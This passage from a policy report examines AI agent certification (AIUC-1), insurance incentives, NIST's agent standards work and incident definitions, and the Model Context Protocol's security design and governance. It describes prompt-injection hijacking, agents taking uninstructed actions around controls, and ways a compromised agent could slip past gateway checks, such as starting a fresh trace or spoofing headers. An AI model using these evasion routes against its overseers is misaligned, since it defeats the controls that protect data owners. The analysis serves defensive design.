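AIUC-1 is stricter about testing. It calls for tests at least every three months in six areas: adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks specific to the customer, hallucinations, and tool calls. The filing's example is an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The company shows its list of permitted tools, its transaction limits and its records of tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, read restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. The report records the pass criterion, any failures, and the results after repairs. Because the tester has tried to make the agent break its rules, this is better evidence than a screenshot of a rule.

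Some AIUC-1 requirements accept weaker evidence than others. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and society. The July text supports his warning for the society requirements, which let a company "implement or document" guardrails, including those against help with chemical or biological weapons.

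### Who tests, who audits and who issues

Schellman, an audit firm, writes on the Cloud Security Alliance's website that most companies complete AIUC-1 certification in four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in a company's controls, help close them, and then run the technical tests. An outside auditor assesses the controls. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

AIUC also accredits the auditors. Schellman was the first, and Sensiba has announced provisional accreditation. BSI, the British standards body, now advertises the certificate in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. These are established firms with reputations to protect, but the vendor chooses which one audits it. Zeltser points out that auditors who compete for repeat business have a reason not to examine vendors too closely.

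Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 face the same commercial temptation, but national accreditation bodies supervise them, whereas no comparable outside body accredits AIUC. The accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow ISO/IEC 42006, a separate standard for organisations that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates (ISO, 2025). The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation body, requires a certifier to resist "commercial, financial or other pressures" and to keep responsibility for its own decisions.

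One certified product, Fieldguide's (2026) audit platform, supports AIUC-1 audits, so a certified agent may help auditors certify others. Another comes from ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. That number is hard to interpret without knowing the pass mark and how varied the attacks were, since 5,000 versions of one planted sentence would test very little. ElevenLabs also gave technical advice on the standard, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, so it knew the requirements better than most applicants would.

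Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data flows the audit covers. In July AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, but for the Board's glossary rather than for AIUC-1. A buyer of the sales agent should check that the certificate covers the version on offer, with its mail tool switched on.

### Does insurance keep the tests honest?

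AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives them a reason to test properly, because AIUC would bear the losses on agents it certifies. The summary of Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a Schellman auditor, describes the tester as having "skin in the game". The argument has some force, because an ordinary auditor gets paid whether or not the client later has an incident.

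The objection is that AIUC also gains from every certificate. It writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance they make possible. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at each step, and compares the arrangement with credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

AIUC's incentive to be strict depends on how much of each loss it would bear. Suppose that passing an agent that should fail earns AIUC a $20,000 profit on the certificate but adds a 1% chance of a $5 million claim. The expected cost of the claim is $50,000. If AIUC bore the whole loss, passing the agent wouldn't be worth the risk. If it bore only a tenth, its expected cost would fall to $5,000 and passing the agent would be profitable, at least until AIUC's reputation suffered.

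Public evidence suggests that other companies carry much of the risk. Coverager reports AIUC's claim that its policies cover losses up to $50 million and are backed by "the world's most trusted insurers", and Zeno.FM mentions Lloyd's of London. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. If the insurers behind the policies do carry much of the risk, they would have the strongest reason to demand honest tests. They could inspect AIUC's methods or withdraw their backing, but they may need several years of claims to recognise a problem.

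Companies also buy insurance separately from certification, so AIUC faces no insured loss from a certified agent if the company never buys a policy. Even an insurer that bears the whole loss has little financial reason to test for harms that its policy excludes. AIUC would strengthen its case by publishing the share of insured losses it bears and the proportion of certified agents that are insured.

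In the filing, AIUC discloses its commercial interest. It also argues against relying on any one scheme, because if many institutions trust the same few assurance providers or test methods, a flaw in those methods can mislead all of them at once.

### When the model changes

The effect of a model update depends on what the certificate covers.

| Scheme | What it covers | After a supplier replaces the model |
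|---|---|---|
| STAR for AI Level 2 | An organisation's management of AI and its answers on the Matrix | The certificate can stand; auditors later review how the company handled the change |
| AARM Conformant | A product that checks agents' actions | AARM has no stated rule on new reviews |
| AIUC-1 | An identified agent system, with its tools and settings | The company approves and tests the change; outside tests follow within three months |

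An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits. *ISO 42001 recertification*, a guide from the compliance-software vendor Sprinto, states that auditors at renewal trace about 10 to 20 AI systems from end to end and review how the organisation introduced new language models. This makes sense for a management certificate, because a well-run company should be able to change models safely. But the auditors might not trace the sales agent.

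A new model matters more to an AIUC-1 certificate, because the earlier tests measured the old model's behaviour. AIUC-1 requires a company to decide in advance which changes need formal approval, name a person to approve them, and test the system before deployment. Its guidance lists model selection as one such change and gives a 10% shift in evaluation performance as an example of a material effect. A 10% threshold would be too loose for checking whether the sales agent sends reports to the right recipients, because an agent that went from misdirecting no reports to misdirecting one in twenty would stay within it.

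None of the July requirements suspends a certificate when the model changes. If the supplier replaces the model the day after a quarterly test, the agent could send about 65 daily reports before the next test. Until then, the company's own tests would be the only check on the new model. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

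AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board goes further than its own standard, recommending that banks reassess an agent after changes to its model, instructions, tools, permissions or memory. Under this advice, a bank can reassess only the affected parts if it can show that the rest is unchanged. The same rule would suit AIUC-1, along with a public record of the configuration each certificate covers.

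The Alliance also plans to certify agents through TAISE-Agent, a counterpart to its Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) certificate for people, which it developed with Northeastern University. In April it listed "professional and agent certification" among the foundation's programmes but gave no requirements for either. Like an ATF track record, a TAISE-Agent certificate would mean little after the agent's model changed, so it will need an expiry rule tied to the agent's configuration.

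### Incidents at certified firms

There seems to be no published evidence yet on whether certified firms have fewer incidents. AIUC's filing contains no incident or claims figures, although the company will collect such data if its insurance business grows.

It would be difficult to compare certified and uncertified firms fairly. Firms that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with, so a lower incident rate among them wouldn't prove that certification helped. The groups would also have to be fairly large. If 20% of uncertified firms had an incident each year and certification halved that rate, a study would need about 200 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

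Firms would also have to count incidents the same way. AIUC has proposed a common classification for incidents and near misses that covers the source of the failure, the harm, the time to detection and the control that limited the loss. If insurers and certifiers adopted it, every firm would count an email stopped by the kill switch as a near miss and one that reached a stranger as an incident.

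## The AI Agent Standards Initiative at NIST

Insurers, certifiers and vendors need a definition of an agent incident that they all accept if they are to count incidents the same way. In the United States, the obvious candidate to write it is NIST, the standards agency within the Department of Commerce, which doesn't sell control planes or certificates for agents. But NIST can't force companies to use what it writes.

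### What NIST can and can't do

NIST's work on agents runs mainly through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre was originally the AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It took its current name when an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

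According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, CAISI helps industry develop voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluates AI capabilities that may threaten national security. It also represents US interests abroad, partly to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These functions give it no power over vendors, so if the maker of the sales agent ignored every NIST document, CAISI couldn't fine the company or take its product off the market.

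In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, including securely deploying American AI, spreading AI through the US economy, and shaping the international environment in favour of US AI. CAISI therefore both promotes the technology and advises on its risks. These aims are compatible as long as insecure agents put customers off, but they could conflict over a rule that made agents safer but slower, such as requiring human approval for every email to an outside address.

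### The three pillars

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* argues that companies will adopt agents slowly if they can't rely on them or connect them to other systems. The stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the work under each pillar:

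- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. It also works with other agencies to keep US leadership in international standards bodies.
- **Community-led protocols.** NIST looks for barriers that stop agent protocols from working together. The National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source projects in this area.
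- **Research.** NIST studies how to identify and authenticate agents, and develops security evaluations to inform protocol designers and help consumers compare products.

The evaluations could help a buyer most directly, because two vendors' sales agents would face the same attacks. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports that CAISI had already evaluated agent "hijacking" by planted instructions. CAISI concluded that evaluators need shared frameworks that keep improving, and tests that anticipate weaknesses nobody has found yet.

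### What the security consultation found

On 8 January, before the launch, CAISI published a request for information in the Federal Register (2026), with responses due by 9 March. CAISI asked for concrete examples and recommendations on threats to agents, security practices, assessment methods, ways to limit and monitor an agent's environment, and wider policy and research needs.

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted over 80 substantive comments. The respondents included AI laboratories, cloud providers, banks, identity vendors, trade associations and university researchers. Most wanted NIST to extend its existing security frameworks instead of building a new one for agents. They regarded planted instructions as the main threat and didn't trust models to resist them. Two filings cited attacks that got past such defences more than 90% of the time when the attacker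 adapted to them. Several respondents, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, therefore asked for at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. This supports the basic design of AARM, although some of the companies that asked for this sell security products.

The respondents agreed less about the details. Many wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity, but they disagreed about what to base it on. GoDaddy proposed a naming service tied to web domains, for example, while the OpenID Foundation wanted signed metadata. Trade associations asked for voluntary guidance without detailed prescriptions. Researchers at Princeton asked for protocols to evaluate agents, and argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%. If those figures refer to single actions, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would fail about once a day at the lower figure and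 about once every 100 days at the higher one. ACT, which represents app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small firms.

Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that federal incident rules don't fit harm caused by an agent that has permission to act. For example, a sales agent could email the customer table to a stranger without anyone having broken into the system.

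In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, which NIST published in May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among commenters that security concerns hold back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters asked the government to provide implementation guidance, share information and promote standards. Ten weeks is a quick turnaround for such an analysis, but the document only summarizes requests, so a company that had asked for guidance on its sales agent did not get it there.

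### The identity paper and its 600 responses

A separate NIST unit, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), builds example security systems from commercial products. In February it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), with comments due by 2 April. The proposed project would show how companies can apply existing identity standards, such as OAuth 2.0, to agents, and would produce a practice guide detailing a working example.

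Their questions to readers are a good list of unsolved problems. They asked how to give an agent "least privilege", meaning only the access it needs, when nobody can fully predict what it will do. They also asked how to decide whether a user may see an agent's answer that combines several sources. For example, a user may be allowed to read sales by region and the list of who covers each region, but not a ranking of individual salespeople, which the agent could produce by combining the two.

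Another question was how agents can keep a tamper-proof log of their "actions and intent". Cryptography can protect the log, but it can't ensure that the recorded intent reliably explains why the agent acted.

Booth and colleagues limited the project to agents inside an organisation. A company could use the guide for its own sales agent, but not for a stranger's shopping agent that visits its website. They left that harder case for possible later work.

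The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST used them in a blog post in August, NIST's *Back to the Future*, which warns companies against five habits:

- sharing a person's password with an agent
- giving agents long-lived keys
- granting access that is too broad
- running agents under a user's local account
- relying too heavily on human approval

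The sales agent would instead have a short-lived credential for the sales table and its own identifier, linked to Alice. NIST says companies can do most of this with existing standards.

Commenters mostly welcomed the post, but several thought identity was the easier part. One pointed out that an agent can have valid permission for every step and still exceed its original authority. Another argued that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. Some commenters were promoting their own designs, but their objection describes the sales agent's central problem, which is that it can do harm by combining two permitted actions.

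In its response to the security request, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said that users and agents expect detailed control from identity systems that organisations are still improving and deploying. For example, a company can't give an agent a narrow credential if its database only accepts a single password that grants access to everything.

Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The demonstration has moved more slowly. Galluzzo still described it as planned in the programme for a conference session on 10 November, nine months after the concept paper.

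CAISI took registrations for its sector listening sessions until 20 March and planned to begin them in April, to discuss what stops particular industries from adopting agents. NIST doesn't seem to have published an account of the sessions, so outsiders can't tell which industries took part or whether the sessions changed its plans.

### A federal definition of an agent incident

CAISI's most concrete guidance on agents came from a different process. In October 2026, it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the document to a workshop in May and a recommendation in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan.

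The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to companies that deploy them. Several of the practices describe a control plane without using the term. An organisation should limit each agent's access to what its task needs, route necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, automate the enforcement of its control policy, and be able to stop an agent quickly. It should also assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in its security settings.

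The document also begins to fill the gap that Anthropic and Microsoft had described. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If the sales agent found a way around its recipient list without anyone telling it to, that could be a control incident. NIST and its partners count an attacker's instruction as an instruction, so a workaround prompted by a sentence planted in a customer record wouldn't qualify. It would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident if it met the existing federal definition.

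This distinction helps investigators, because an agent that exceeds its task unprompted may need different repairs from one that obeyed an attacker. But it could distort statistics, because an investigator may not know for weeks whether an attacker planted a sentence, and a company that reported only control incidents would leave out the threat that worried respondents most.

Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The practices include coordinating with affected parties and setting up a channel for reports from outsiders. But they are voluntary, so a customer whose data an agent had leaked couldn't use them to make the company disclose the leak.

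### Rewriting a federal control for agents

NIST's control overlays are a more detailed project. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which federal agencies use for their own systems. An overlay adapts a selection of those controls to a particular technology. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, two of which involve agents, either working alone or with other agents.

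For each control, an overlay can change the requirement, set a value that the catalogue leaves open (such as how often to scan for weaknesses), or add to the explanatory discussion. In January, NIST (2026) showed how this would work in an outline for predictive AI, such as a model that screens job applications, with control AC-06 (least privilege) as one example. In the August blog post and the October practices, NIST advised organisations to limit agents' access, but it hasn't yet published a version of AC-06 for agents.

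| Version | Whose access it limits | In the sales example |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06 in the general catalogue | People and the programs that act for them | Alice can read the sales tables but not payroll |
| AC-06 in the outline for predictive AI | Users, services, models and data pipelines | A model that forecasts sales can read past sales and nothing else |
| October practices for agents | Agents' access to information, systems and tools | The agent can query the sales table and use the mail tool |

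An agent version of AC-06 might, for example, require an organisation to give an agent only the tools, data and recipients its current task needs, and to withdraw them when the task ends. This would be fairly easy to apply to the sales agent, which does the same job every day, but harder for a general assistant, whose next task nobody knows in advance.

In the January outline, NIST changed only the discussion for AC-06 and nine of the other ten sample controls. For the remaining control, it changed the discussion and a value. It added no requirements. This approach helps auditors, who can keep testing the requirements they know with better advice on where to look. But it may be too cautious for agents, because least privilege limits each permission separately. A useful agent overlay would probably need a requirement about sequences of actions, like the one in AARM.

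The project is behind schedule. NIST aimed to release its first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved that to between April and June 2026, put the agent volume last in the series, and promised final versions of all volumes in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the January outline as its latest text and both agent overlays only as proposed uses. NIST says organisations won't have to use the overlays even when they are finished.

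### Does voluntary guidance work?

Supporters of NIST's approach argue that the people who build agents know the most about them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, urges governments to encourage industry-led standards and to match rules to the risks of each use. In Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, two industry coalitions argue more narrowly that NIST's long experience with digital identity makes it well placed to guide companies on linking an agent to the person who authorised it.

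The consultations support the argument about knowledge, because NIST heard from firms that build models, run clouds, issue identities and isolate software, and no regulator is likely to employ experts in all of these fields. The argument about speed is weaker. AARM already had three Conformant products by the time NIST published its summary of comments in May, and companies still had no federal draft for agents a year after NIST proposed the overlays.

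NIST's best reply is that much of the advice isn't new. A company can stop sharing passwords with its sales agent without an agent overlay. But a commenter from Atsign, which makes identity software for agents, argued under the August post that companies took these shortcuts because they were the quickest way to get an agent working. "You do not fix that with guidance," the commenter wrote, and called for products that make the safe choice the easy one. Companies also can't fall back on older standards for problems without an established solution, such as harmful combinations of permitted actions.

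NIST's guidance may end up binding companies in practice, despite complaints that it binds nobody. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect", because courts can use them to judge whether a company was negligent, government buyers can write them into contracts, and insurers can require them. A vendor selling its agent to a federal agency might then have little choice but to follow the guidance. According to NIST, CAISI already has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation in federal procurement.

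But this would also make NIST's mistakes more harmful. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that if NIST built its guidance around one company's identity system, every other firm would have to build to that design, and its owner would gain a lasting advantage. They don't think any single firm can currently dominate the process, because the market is too fragmented. A shared security test would carry less of this risk than a recommended design. CAISI could publish a method for planting instructions in customer records and looking for routes around the checkpoint, and any vendor could take the test, whatever identity system it used.

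## The Agentic AI Foundation and the Model Context Protocol

A shared protocol can build safeguards into the software developers use to connect an agent to its tools, which guidance can't do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a widely used protocol of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of MCP's software kits have passed 400 million, a fourfold increase this year. The number of developers is far smaller because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, but a rule in MCP still reaches many agents.

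### A call from the sales agent

MCP connects three kinds of program. The host is the AI application, in this case the software around the sales agent's model. A server offers tools, such as one that sends email. A client runs inside the host and communicates with one server, so the sales agent needs one client for the sales database and another for the mail system.

The client asks the server for its tools with a request called `tools/list`, and the host gives the list to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request. In the format of the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post, the main parts of the request for the sales report might look like this:

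```
Mcp-Name: send_email
Mcp-Method: tools/call

{"jsonrpc":"2.0", "id":7, "method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"send_email",
   "arguments":{"to":"leadership-team",
     "subject":"Q3 sales", "body":"Sales by region ..."},
   "_meta":{"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
     {"name":"sales-agent", "version":"1.0"}}}}
```

A full request would also include the protocol version, the client's capabilities and, if the server requires authorization, an access token. The server sends the email and returns a result, which the host adds to the model's next input.

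| Question | What MCP provides | What the company still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools exist? | The server's list | Which of them this agent should have |
| Who is calling? | A name that the client gives itself, plus a token if the server requires one | Whether to trust the client behind the token |
| With what authorization? | A token for this particular server | How much access the token should give |
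| Does a person agree? | A way for the server to ask | When to ask, and whether anyone reads the question |
| Is this email a good idea? | Nothing | All of it |

The call has no standard field for Alice's original request. A gateway that receives only this call can't determine whether she wanted the email, and a call that sent the customer table to a stranger would have the same form.

The server can request confirmation in the middle of a call by returning a result marked "input_required" with its question. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. In the release post, a manager at the database company Supabase says its tools could use this to check with the user before running a query that deletes data. This resembles AARM's STEP_UP, but the tool's developer decides when to request confirmation. The answer also comes back through the client, so the server has to rely on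 the host to have put the question to a person.

### The specification of 28 July 2026

Under the previous version of the MCP specification, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server could then issue a session ID for the client to repeat in every later request. MCP's maintainers removed the handshake and the session ID in July. Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy of the server can answer it. The maintainers chose this "stateless" design for reliability and scale, but it also affects security.

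Without the handshake, clients needed another way to find out what a server supports. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires servers to answer a new request, `server/discover`, with their protocol versions, capabilities and identity. Clients may skip it and call a tool directly. The answer is only the server's description of itself, so a fake mail server could also return a valid answer.

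The two lines beginning "Mcp-" in the example are also new requirements. They repeat the method and the tool's name outside the body of the message, so a gateway doesn't have to read the email to stop the sales agent from using `send_email`. They don't show who will receive the email, but the July version also supports headers that repeat a tool's parameters. With a header for the recipient, a gateway could check the address against a fixed list, again without reading the email.

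However, the header and the body can differ. A compromised client could put a harmless tool's name in the header and `send_email` in the body. The specification defines an error for mismatched headers, but a gateway that reads only the header depends on the server to catch the mismatch.

The July version also formalises extensions, which are optional features with their own version numbers. Tasks lets a server return a handle for a long job so that the client can check on it later. MCP Apps lets a server supply an interactive page that runs inside the host. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, the host shows the page in a sandboxed frame and can review its template beforehand. If Alice presses "send" on such a page, her action goes through the same consent and audit steps as a direct tool call. A third extension puts authorization under a company's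 central control. Because extensions are optional, a buyer can't assume that a product with MCP support includes any of them.

### Authorization

Authorization is optional in MCP. WorkOS (2026), which sells login and authorization software, explains that servers using HTTP should implement authorization, while servers that run locally should take credentials from their environment. Because "should" allows exceptions, a buyer needs to ask whether a remote server checks tokens.

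Where they apply, the Model Context Protocol (2026) authorization rules are fairly strict. They build on OAuth, a common standard for giving a program limited access without sharing a password. A client must name the server for which it wants a token, and a server must reject tokens meant for any other server, so a token for the sales database won't work at the mail server. A server also must not pass a client's token on to another service, which might otherwise accept the token while unable to tell who sent the request.

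The July version addresses an attack on clients that use several authorization servers, the systems that issue tokens. A malicious server could trick a client into sending it a code issued by an honest server. If a response names its issuer, clients must now check that the name matches the issuer they expected. But the specification only says that authorization servers SHOULD include the name, and clients can't make this check when it is missing.

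*AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes a problem more particular to MCP. Developers usually register an application by hand with each service it will use, but MCP clients and servers often connect without any earlier contact. One solution was for clients to register themselves automatically. The maintainers now discourage this and prefer that each client publish a document about itself, which an authorization server can look up. The document gives the authorization server a more stable identity to check, though a dishonest developer can publish one too.

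### Memory without sessions

AARM requires a control system to keep a record of what an agent has already done, for example that it read the customer table before trying to send an email. A session number was a convenient label for this history but never a complete solution, because servers didn't have to issue one and each session covered only one client and one server. The database and the mail system would have had separate sessions unless the agent reached both through a single gateway.

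A gateway now has to find its own label for linking the calls in a task. The access token can identify Alice and the agent, but it may cover several tasks. If she looks up a customer in the morning, a rule about sensitive data could block an unrelated email in the afternoon. A trace identifier is more precise because it marks the calls that belong to one task. The July version documents how to include one from OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software. But the client supplies the identifier, so a compromised agent could start a new trace just before sending an email the rule should block, and its history would appear empty.

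For ordinary application data, the release post recommends a handle, a label that a server's tool issues and the model passes back with later calls. The post lists the handle's visibility to the model as one advantage, but this is a weakness in a security check because a planted instruction could make the model omit the handle. The safest arrangement is probably to attach strict rules to the verified identity in the token and use the trace only for detail. This will sometimes block a legitimate email, but it prevents the agent from avoiding rules triggered by its earlier actions simply by changing a label.

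Copies of the gateway also have to share that history. Suppose a company runs four copies, each with a separate memory, and requests go to them at random. After the agent reads the customer table, its request to send an email has a 75% chance of reaching a copy with no record of the read. A shared database fixes this, but every check then depends on that database.

A smaller problem arises when the connection fails before the server's answer arrives. The July rules require the client to send the request again under a new number, but the mail server may already have sent the report. In that case, the leadership team gets it twice unless the tool detects the repeat.

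A check that runs inside the agent's own software avoids most of this, because that software still has the whole conversation. Anyone whose checks run elsewhere can consult a guide to hardening servers under the new design, published by the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP. The foundation's summary of the guide lists state handles, routing headers, caching and retries among the topics.

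### Conformance tests and kit tiers

Most developers use a software development kit (SDK) for their programming language and never write an MCP message by hand. An error in an SDK can spread to every product built with it. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* defines three tiers for the official SDKs. The last row below shows their tiers in late August 2026, as listed in Model Context Protocol's *SDKs*.

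| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate in conformance tests | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| New protocol features | Before the new version's release | Within six months | No commitment |
| Time to sort new issues | Two business days | A month | No requirement |
| Time to fix critical bugs | Seven days | Two weeks | No requirement |
| Stable release | Required, with clear version numbers | At least one | Not required |
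| Kits | TypeScript, Python, C#, Go, Rust | Java, Ruby | Swift, PHP, Kotlin |

Critical bugs include any security flaw scoring 7.0 or more out of 10 on the usual severity scale, so the Tier 1 deadline is a useful commitment to buyers on security fixes.

To move a kit up a tier, its maintainers must assess it themselves, submit evidence on GitHub, show that the latest stable release passes the tests, and get approval from the SDK Working Group. The group can demote a Tier 1 kit if any existing test fails continuously for four weeks. The group's charter makes the maintainers of every official kit members by default, so they judge each other's work and possibly their own. This is less of a problem than it would be for AARM, because a separate project writes and publishes the tests, and anyone can rerun them to check a 100% pass rate.

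A kit's tier can still hide authorization failures. In an August audit, the PHP kit passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, and Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* attributes 38 of the 40 failures to authorization. The kit's developers had already listed those failures publicly. Tier 2 requires the client to pass 80% of its tests, or 40 of the 50. The ten remaining failures could all concern authorization, so a Tier 2 kit could fail about a quarter of the 39 authorization tests.

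The tier rules count only tests for the version of the specification that a kit targets. The Ruby kit rose from Tier 3 to Tier 2 over the summer, and according to the Model Context Protocol announcement of the kit's 1.0 release, it passes 100% of the tests for two versions from 2025. That result doesn't cover the July changes. Under the Tier 2 rules, the Ruby developers have until late January 2027 to add support for those changes. No tier requires support for extensions, including the one for company-controlled authorization.

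The maintainers have also tried to keep the tests consistent with the specification. Under the Model Context Protocol proposal SEP-2484, anyone proposing a change to the protocol must link each MUST and SHOULD to a test or document why there isn't one. AARM could usefully adopt this rule. But the tests only check messages, so a Tier 1 SDK could pass them and still send the customer table to an unauthorized recipient.

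### From Anthropic to the Linux Foundation

Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) when the Linux Foundation launched it on 9 December 2025. The other two founding projects were goose, an agent framework from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving coding agents instructions about a project (Linux Foundation, 2025). The foundation has since added A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, and agentgateway, which routes agents' requests to tools and could serve as an enforcement point. In October 2026 it added four more projects, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

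A project can join the foundation before it is mature. Surtani (2026), in *Catch Them Early*, explains that new projects can now enter a "Sandbox" stage if they have a working implementation, a named maintainer and either some outside interest or a credible case for the project. They then have a year to apply for the next stage, which requires production use by two unaffiliated organisations.

Companies pay for the foundation through membership. The Agentic AI Foundation membership page gives these prices for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

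| Level | Fee | Formal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat for each member |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared board seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Working groups and committee nominations |
| Associate | Free for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | No vote |

The eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Platinum membership is limited to eight, so no other organization can buy a guaranteed board seat while all of them stay. The foundation's announcements name at least 29 Gold members. At listed prices, those 29 would together pay $5.8 million, and the Platinum members $2.8 million. Gold members have one representative on the board, Zhong Wu of Shopify, according to Nalley, who chairs the board and works for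 Amazon Web Services. Total membership grew from 146 in February to 305 in October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), but this didn't change the balance of board seats between Platinum and Gold members.

The board appointed a Technical Committee with one person from each Platinum member to review new projects. Anyone can watch its meetings. The board also set up seven working groups, including ones on identity and trust, security and privacy, and governance and regulation. These groups send proposals to the board and the committee but cannot change MCP.

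### Who can change the protocol

Suppose an engineer at a security company wants every MCP call to carry Alice's original request, so gateways can compare it with the agent's action. She first discusses the idea with the relevant MCP working group, which must agree to sponsor it, and then submits a Specification Enhancement Proposal on GitHub. The Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, vote on it, and either of the two Lead Maintainers can veto the result. Her employer's membership fee doesn't give her a vote at any step.

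The Model Context Protocol governance page reserves no posts for companies and treats maintainers as individuals. It lists them without their employers, although the project and the foundation name some of those employers elsewhere.

| Maintainer | Post | Employer in 2026 announcements |
|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead | Anthropic |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead | Anthropic |
| Paul Carleton | Core | Anthropic |
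| Clare Liguori | Core | Amazon Web Services |
| Nick Cooper | Core | OpenAI |
| Peter Alexander, Caitie McCaffrey, Kurtis Van Gent | Core | Not given |

Under the Model Context Protocol rules on roles, Lead Maintainers serve for life. They appoint and remove Core Maintainers, and if one Lead Maintainer leaves, the other chooses the successor. Delimarsky, who became a Lead Maintainer in April, also helps lead the project's Security Interest Group, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement.

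The Agentic AI Foundation's paying members decide which projects it hosts, while MCP's maintainers decide what the protocol requires. This division protects MCP from a company that wants to buy a favourable rule, but it leaves the final decision with two employees of the company that created the protocol. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) calls the foundation a "neutral home" that "governs" the core standards, but "governs" is too strong a word for its role in MCP.

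So far the record is better than the formal rules suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI developed MCP Apps together, partly from OpenAI's software, and Amazon Web Services contributed Tasks. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare publicly supported the July release, even though it broke older software. The governance page and the April announcement mention no occasion when a Lead Maintainer overruled the others. But the large companies all wanted most of these changes, so they don't show what happens when interests conflict. The engineer's proposal might show this, because Anthropic also makes host applications and would have to change them to pass on users' requests.

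The other companies have some protection. Lead Maintainers are supposed to explain their reasoning publicly, and the project must record its decisions on a Discord server open to all maintainers. MCP's open licence also lets anyone copy the specification and develop it separately, though a rival version would have to win over the developers behind those 400 million monthly downloads. A simpler safeguard would be an amendment letting a two-thirds majority of the Core Maintainers override a veto. However, only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment, and the same majority of Core Maintainers and the Linux Foundation's legal entity for the project would both have to approve it.

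## Identity and delegated authority: the IETF, the OpenID Foundation and the W3C

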